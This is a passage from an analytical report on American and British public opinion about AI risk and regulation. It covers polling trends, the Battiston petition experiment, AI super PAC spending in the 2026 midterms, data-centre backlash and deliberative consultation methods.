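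News about rogue systems might have raised fears of extinction without changing expectations of daily life. Quinnipiac's 73% is not evidence of a rise in those fears without an earlier reading. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. It gives no readings in between, so the rise among liberals could have come at any time in those three years. The lack of change among conservatives suggests that repeated warnings from AI executives did not change their views, as in the Engagious dial tests, or that something else cancelled out the effect.

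The warnings came from people whom the public distrusts. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people were also worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), even after agents had been in the news that summer.

A survey already under way when an unexpected event occurs can measure the event's effect on opinion better than monthly polls can. People interviewed the day before serve as a control group for people interviewed the day after, as long as the two groups are alike and nothing else shifted opinion that week. Because people who answer promptly often differ from those who need reminders, researchers check that age, education and party match across the two groups. They also check whether opinion was already changing before the event. An announcement that leaked days earlier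 makes a poor test because some of the "before" group have already heard about it.

Few AI surveys are large enough to measure how a single event affects opinion. Annenberg's summer survey ran for 34 days and averaged about 39 interviews a day. It would have reached about 540 people in the two weeks before an event in the middle of that period and 540 in the two weeks after, giving a margin of error of 6 points on the difference. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a daily American tracker built partly to compare opinion before, during and after incidents. The tracker replaced a weekly survey that had asked the same question for 82 weeks, during which average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale. There seems to be no published estimate, from this tracker or any other survey, of how the 2026 incident or warnings affected opinion.

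Social media posts record reactions to events as they happen, but the people who post are not a representative sample of the American public. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets from 117 countries about ChatGPT's launch, which they treat as a "focusing event" that drew collective attention to AI. They found that economic interests and cultural values shaped how people made sense of it. Because people choose whether and when to post, a change in tone after an event may reflect a change in who is posting, even if nobody changed their mind.

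### Whether the explanation works in Britain

If American concern rose mainly because of Donald Trump's policies or local fights over data centres, countries without them should show a much smaller rise. ONS, Britain's official statistics office, has asked adults in Great Britain three times whether AI brings more benefits or more risks. The share saying more risks was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The share answering "don't know" fell from 10% to 5% between the last two surveys, so people making up their minds can account for at most 5 of the 13 points. The rest of the increase must have come from people who had a more favourable view of AI in 2024.

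Concern rose in Britain after the jump on Pew's American question and at about the same time as the increase in Quinnipiac's harm figure. This timing makes causes the two countries share, such as more capable AI and news of layoffs, more likely than purely American ones. It also makes the September warnings less likely to be the main cause. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported on British opinion after a week of such warnings, but most of the increase that ONS measured must already have happened by June.

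Causes shared across countries should have affected western Europe too, but YouGov found that people there are less negative about AI than people in English-speaking countries. Use of AI can't easily explain the difference, because YouGov found that broadly similar numbers of workers and students use it across the countries. People in English-speaking countries may read more of the same news, since most of the leading AI companies, and the executives and researchers who warn about them, speak to the press in English. Testing this would require repeating an identically worded question over time in both groups of countries, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare even within the United States.

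## Whether changed beliefs turn into pressure for oversight

By late 2026 about two-thirds of Americans wanted more AI regulation, but legislators can safely ignore a majority that never votes, donates or writes letters over the issue. Most experiments on AI opinion measure only what people think minutes after reading something, not whether they act on it. In autumn 2024, Battiston and colleagues tested both in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either a fictitious politician's statement about AI or nothing, then said whether politicians should intervene. The researchers then offered them real petitions to sign.

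### Three statements and three petitions

The pessimistic statement warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, while the optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. A third, balanced statement called the effects uncertain, described both possibilities and made both promises.

Each statement had a matching petition on Change.org, a public petition website. Participants saw all three petitions and said which, if any, they were willing to sign. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group. In that group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign at least one petition.

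| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign anything. This drop in willingness came mainly from people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effect on jobs. A politician who says the effects are uncertain may give such people a reason to wait.

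Battiston and colleagues describe their results as similar in all three countries, but the fall in willingness was statistically significant only in the United States. The optimistic statement lowered it by 5.1 points in the United States, 1.4 in Germany and 1.9 in Italy. The balanced statement lowered it by 5.1, 2.2 and 3.0 points respectively. The true effect may not be larger in the United States, because the 3.7-point gap between the American and German results for the optimistic statement has a margin of error of about 6 points.

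About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, did. This was partly because the polling company allowed the Change.org link only on the last screen, after several more questions. In Social Change Lab's British trial in 2026, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the 3% partly reflects how and when the researchers asked. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. Reaching that number would require paying every American to take a survey and then giving them the link.

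The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they know how the statements affected promises to sign but not signing itself. Even with matching, 320 signatures across four groups would have been enough to detect only a large effect. The promises may still be informative, assuming that people who are more willing to sign are also more likely to do it.

Battiston and colleagues also think their estimates may be too low. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it before continuing, and the effects roughly doubled when the researchers kept only those who made few mistakes. But this check removed careless people only from the groups that read a statement. The reading-time filter in the 2024 experiment with mock news articles had the same weakness.

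### Why people with opposite views moved closer together

Before showing the statements, Battiston and colleagues asked people to write a few lines on what AI and automation were doing to jobs. Software classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced, 11% as optimistic and most of the rest as "don't know". The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among the pessimists. The balanced and pessimistic statements raised concern about job losses mostly among the optimists.

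By Bayes' rule, people with different beliefs can move closer together after reading the same message. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will reduce the number of jobs, and an optimist thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a warning that is twice as likely to appear if jobs will fall as if they won't. The pessimist should go from 80% to 89% and the optimist from 20% to 33%, which narrows the gap from 60 points to 56. A reassuring message of equal strength would take the pessimist down to 67% and the optimist to 11%, and narrow the gap by the same amount. The gap narrows in both cases because the person who expected the message less changes their estimate more.

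The gap narrowed more than this in the experiment, probably for other reasons as well. The question about intervention had only two answers, so a pessimist who already said yes could not say it more strongly after a warning. Pessimists had also probably heard the case for pessimism before. The politician had no party, so nobody had a partisan reason to reject what he said. In Coppock's experiments on other issues, supporters and opponents moved by similar amounts, and the difference here may come from the yes-or-no question rather than anything special about AI.

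Battiston and colleagues conclude that talking about AI reduces polarisation, but their figures do not show that anyone became more moderate. Their index multiplies the share of optimists by the share of pessimists, then by four, so that it equals 1 when the public splits evenly into two camps. It was 0.33 for people's written opinions and about 0.17 for the petitions they signed, of which 52% were balanced, 36% pessimistic and 12% optimistic. These two figures measure different things. Someone who is sure that AI will destroy jobs can sign the balanced petition because it also asks politicians to protect workers.

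Comparing the randomly formed groups is safer. Relative to the control group, the index for petitions people were willing to sign fell by 0.095 after the balanced statement and 0.037 after the optimistic one, and rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one. Unsurprisingly, a politician who recommends balance makes people choose the balanced petition, but one who warns about AI does not bring the two camps together.

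### Whether this keeps parties away from AI

Battiston and colleagues counted topics in party leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 to late 2025 and in the parties' latest national election programmes, and found that AI and automation hardly featured. They explain this by arguing that populist parties gain little from an issue on which most people are moderate, while mainstream parties cannot use their usual remedies because warnings about AI do not increase support for redistribution or regulation in particular. They also cite earlier work by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring. Nobody knows yet who will win and lose from AI, so parties do not know which voters to appeal to.

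A year later, American candidates were campaigning on AI data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November 2026, after long periods of Republican control, all had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the state's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won.

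This weakens the claim that the structure of opinion keeps parties away from AI, though part of the explanation still holds. Data centres involve none of the uncertainty that Battiston and colleagues describe, because residents know where one will stand and who will own it, and they can ask the county to refuse a permit. Candidates took up data centres, which have identifiable losers and an obvious remedy, but AI's effects on jobs still have neither.

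The experiment also gives parties less reason for caution than the paper suggests. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what the data-centre candidates were saying, raised demand for intervention. Among people over 65 it also raised willingness to sign by nearly 7 points, though this is one of more than a dozen subgroups the researchers examined and could be a chance result.

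The explanation may fit Germany and Italy better. Social Europe reports that 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. It also reports that 35% of continental Europeans thought AI was already harming society, compared with 50% of Americans. A party that campaigned against AI there would start with fewer people who already agreed with it.

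### How a majority can produce little pressure

Suppose 66% of voters want more AI regulation and 20% do not. If the issue decides the vote of 2% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents, a legislator who backs regulation gains the votes of 1.3% of the electorate and loses those of 1%. A 46-point lead in public opinion then produces a net gain of only about 0.3 points in votes, which industry donations could easily outweigh.

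Few voters appear to base their vote on AI. Asking people how important an issue is gives very different results depending on whether they must choose between it and other issues, as the table shows.

| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (published) | American survey panels, Blue Rose Research | Importance of 39 issues | AI 29th |
| April 2026 | Senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News | Voters' top three issues | AI or data centres 6%, inflation 93% |
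| July 2026 | Registered voters, Pew | The one issue candidates should talk about | AI below 4%, economic issues 29% |
| November 2026 | Midterm voters, AP | Most important issue facing the country | Economy about 40%, state of democracy about 30% |

Blue Rose Research also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports from the firm's polling that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is compatible with AI ranking 29th of 39 issues, because those three could be among the ten ranked below it.

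The July question from Pew Research Center (2026) is a demanding test because people had to name an issue without a list. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about seven in ten answers in November were the economy or the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. By contrast, Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of American voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but those voters did not have to choose it over other issues.

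Legislators also act on what they think voters care about. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 5% of Republican staff and 7% of Democratic staff named AI or data centres. If voters' concern had grown since, congressional offices might have been slow to notice. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

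People can use their votes to press for AI regulation only if the candidates offer different policies. Even a voter who cares a great deal about AI will vote on other issues if they see no difference between the parties. In Pew Research Center's July midterm report, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

For these reasons, making more people worried would probably add less pressure than making worried people care more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 83% of Americans who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. If a campaign moved a tenth of all adults from expecting equal good and harm to expecting a very negative impact, and the change in belief had its full apparent effect, the share wanting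 more regulation would rise by 2.6 points, a small addition to an existing majority.

In Battiston and colleagues' follow-up survey, a couple of months after the first, about half of participants said they had become politically active on AI and automation or would do so, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. A quarter had looked up a political leader's position. Legislators don't hear these private conversations, though they may matter in the long run.

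### Whether voters punish candidates for AI money

In April 2026, Politico ran a poll that described two hypothetical candidates and asked people to choose between them, which can show whether an issue affects votes. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group that wanted looser AI regulation than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules, according to a repost of the article, Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). According to TokenPost, the poll covered 2,035 adults, and 41% thought special-interest groups had too much power in politics, while 23% thought their influence was balanced.

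This kind of match-up is better evidence than asking people whether AI money would change their vote. But it tells respondents who funds each candidate, which few voters know in a real election, and its short descriptions leave out most of what people normally use to choose. In a real race, a Republican who dislikes AI money still has to decide whether she dislikes it enough to vote for a Democrat.

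Other polls support the same conclusion, but their methods are weaker. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that AI money was more damaging than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Politico's *Poll: Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) found that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January. Over the same period, supporting data centres went from a slight advantage for a candidate to a disadvantage, and 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed one. People use such questions to say what they already think, so the 47% must include many who would have voted for the Democrat anyway, and the change since January is more informative than the level.

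### What the November 2026 midterms show

Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

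Both networks looked successful during the primaries. An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office counted 25 wins among the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose races had finished, and 10 wins in 11 races for Public First. Voters cannot have endorsed both light regulation and strong safeguards, so these records mostly show that both networks chose likely winners. The cryptocurrency industry did the same on a larger scale. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the industry's main network won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

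The AI networks fought each other directly only once, in the June primary for a Democratic seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that candidates who favoured safety rules were "far from silenced" by that week's primaries. A voter who wanted strict rules could have chosen either man, so the result does not show what New York Democrats think of regulation.

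In November the industry's record was much worse. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina, who lost. It was the group's largest outlay in a competitive general election race. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, though crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

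The AP's survey of voters gives a simpler explanation. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. If that drove the results, Republicans should have lost whichever AI network supported them, and Stan reports that in the closest races most Republicans backed by either network did lose. The one favorable result for Republicans in the September poll that Rothschild described was also on AI, where slightly more voters trusted them than Democrats. They lost Congress seven weeks later, which suggests that trust on AI decided few votes.

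A single election also has too few close races to reveal a modest effect. Suppose half the Democrats in 40 close House races campaigned against data centres, and results typically differed from what polls and past votes predicted by 5 points. The estimated advantage of campaigning against data centres would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which could hide an advantage large enough to decide a close race. Candidates also tend to raise the subject where it is already popular, which would make campaigning on it look more effective than it was.

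The clearest evidence of pressure comes from local votes on data centres, where neither party nor Trump was on the ballot line. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Places that hold such a vote usually have organised opponents, so the count is weak evidence of how the average town would vote, but it does show that people will act on their opposition when offered a binding vote. PBS News notes that data-centre regulation was not on most ballots. None of these measures concerned testing or auditing AI systems, and many people who like AI do not want a data centre nearby, so the opposition probably won't carry over to other kinds of oversight.

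### Asking people to weigh both sides first

Persuasion campaigns choose the arguments that move people most, whereas the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to find out what people would conclude if they considered a proposal the way a legislator should. Its participants read a short briefing on a policy, rate arguments for and against it, and then say what they would recommend. Experts from both sides review the text beforehand. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) presents the program's work for this year's midterms. That work ended with a webinar on 22 October.

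This method answers an objection to ordinary polls on AI. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. Someone who has never thought about such an agency can easily say yes to it. Support means more from people who still want the agency after reading that it might slow down useful products or lack the expertise to judge them.

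A survey that asks for people's judgement only at the end cannot show how far they moved, because it does not record where they started. Even if it also asked at the start, the average would hide people who changed their minds in opposite directions. An unchanged average would be a failure for a campaign but a perfectly good result for an exercise in deliberation, which aims for considered judgement rather than change in a particular direction.

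In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a balanced statement about AI raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, about twice the average effect of the optimistic and pessimistic statements. In AI Impacts' small poll, most people who read an argument about extinction together with its counterarguments lowered their estimate of the risk. These results give only a rough idea of how much a proper briefing would change people's views, because both texts were much shorter than a briefing and people did not have to choose between worked-out policies.

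The choice of arguments still affects the outcome. Whoever writes the briefing decides whether to present an AI agency's main drawback as its cost or the advantage it might give China, and Republicans in particular respond differently to the two. Having both sides review the briefing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the reviewers may agree to leave out something that would have mattered to the public.

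Deliberation reaches too few people to change national opinion, so it can create pressure only through the legislators who hear about the results. Steven Kull, the program's founder, argues that Congress would find common ground more easily if the public had more influence. Voice of the People reports that more than two-thirds of people in each party want news reports on policy to include reliable public opinion data most of the time or always. Reporting such data could correct a legislator's mistaken idea of what constituents want, but it would not show that they will vote on the issue.

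Hearing both sides may make people less inclined to act. Mutz has argued that people who often encounter opposing views take less part in politics, partly because they become less sure of their own. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to sign a petition. If a full briefing does the same, participants would leave with better reasons to support AI oversight but less desire to campaign for it.
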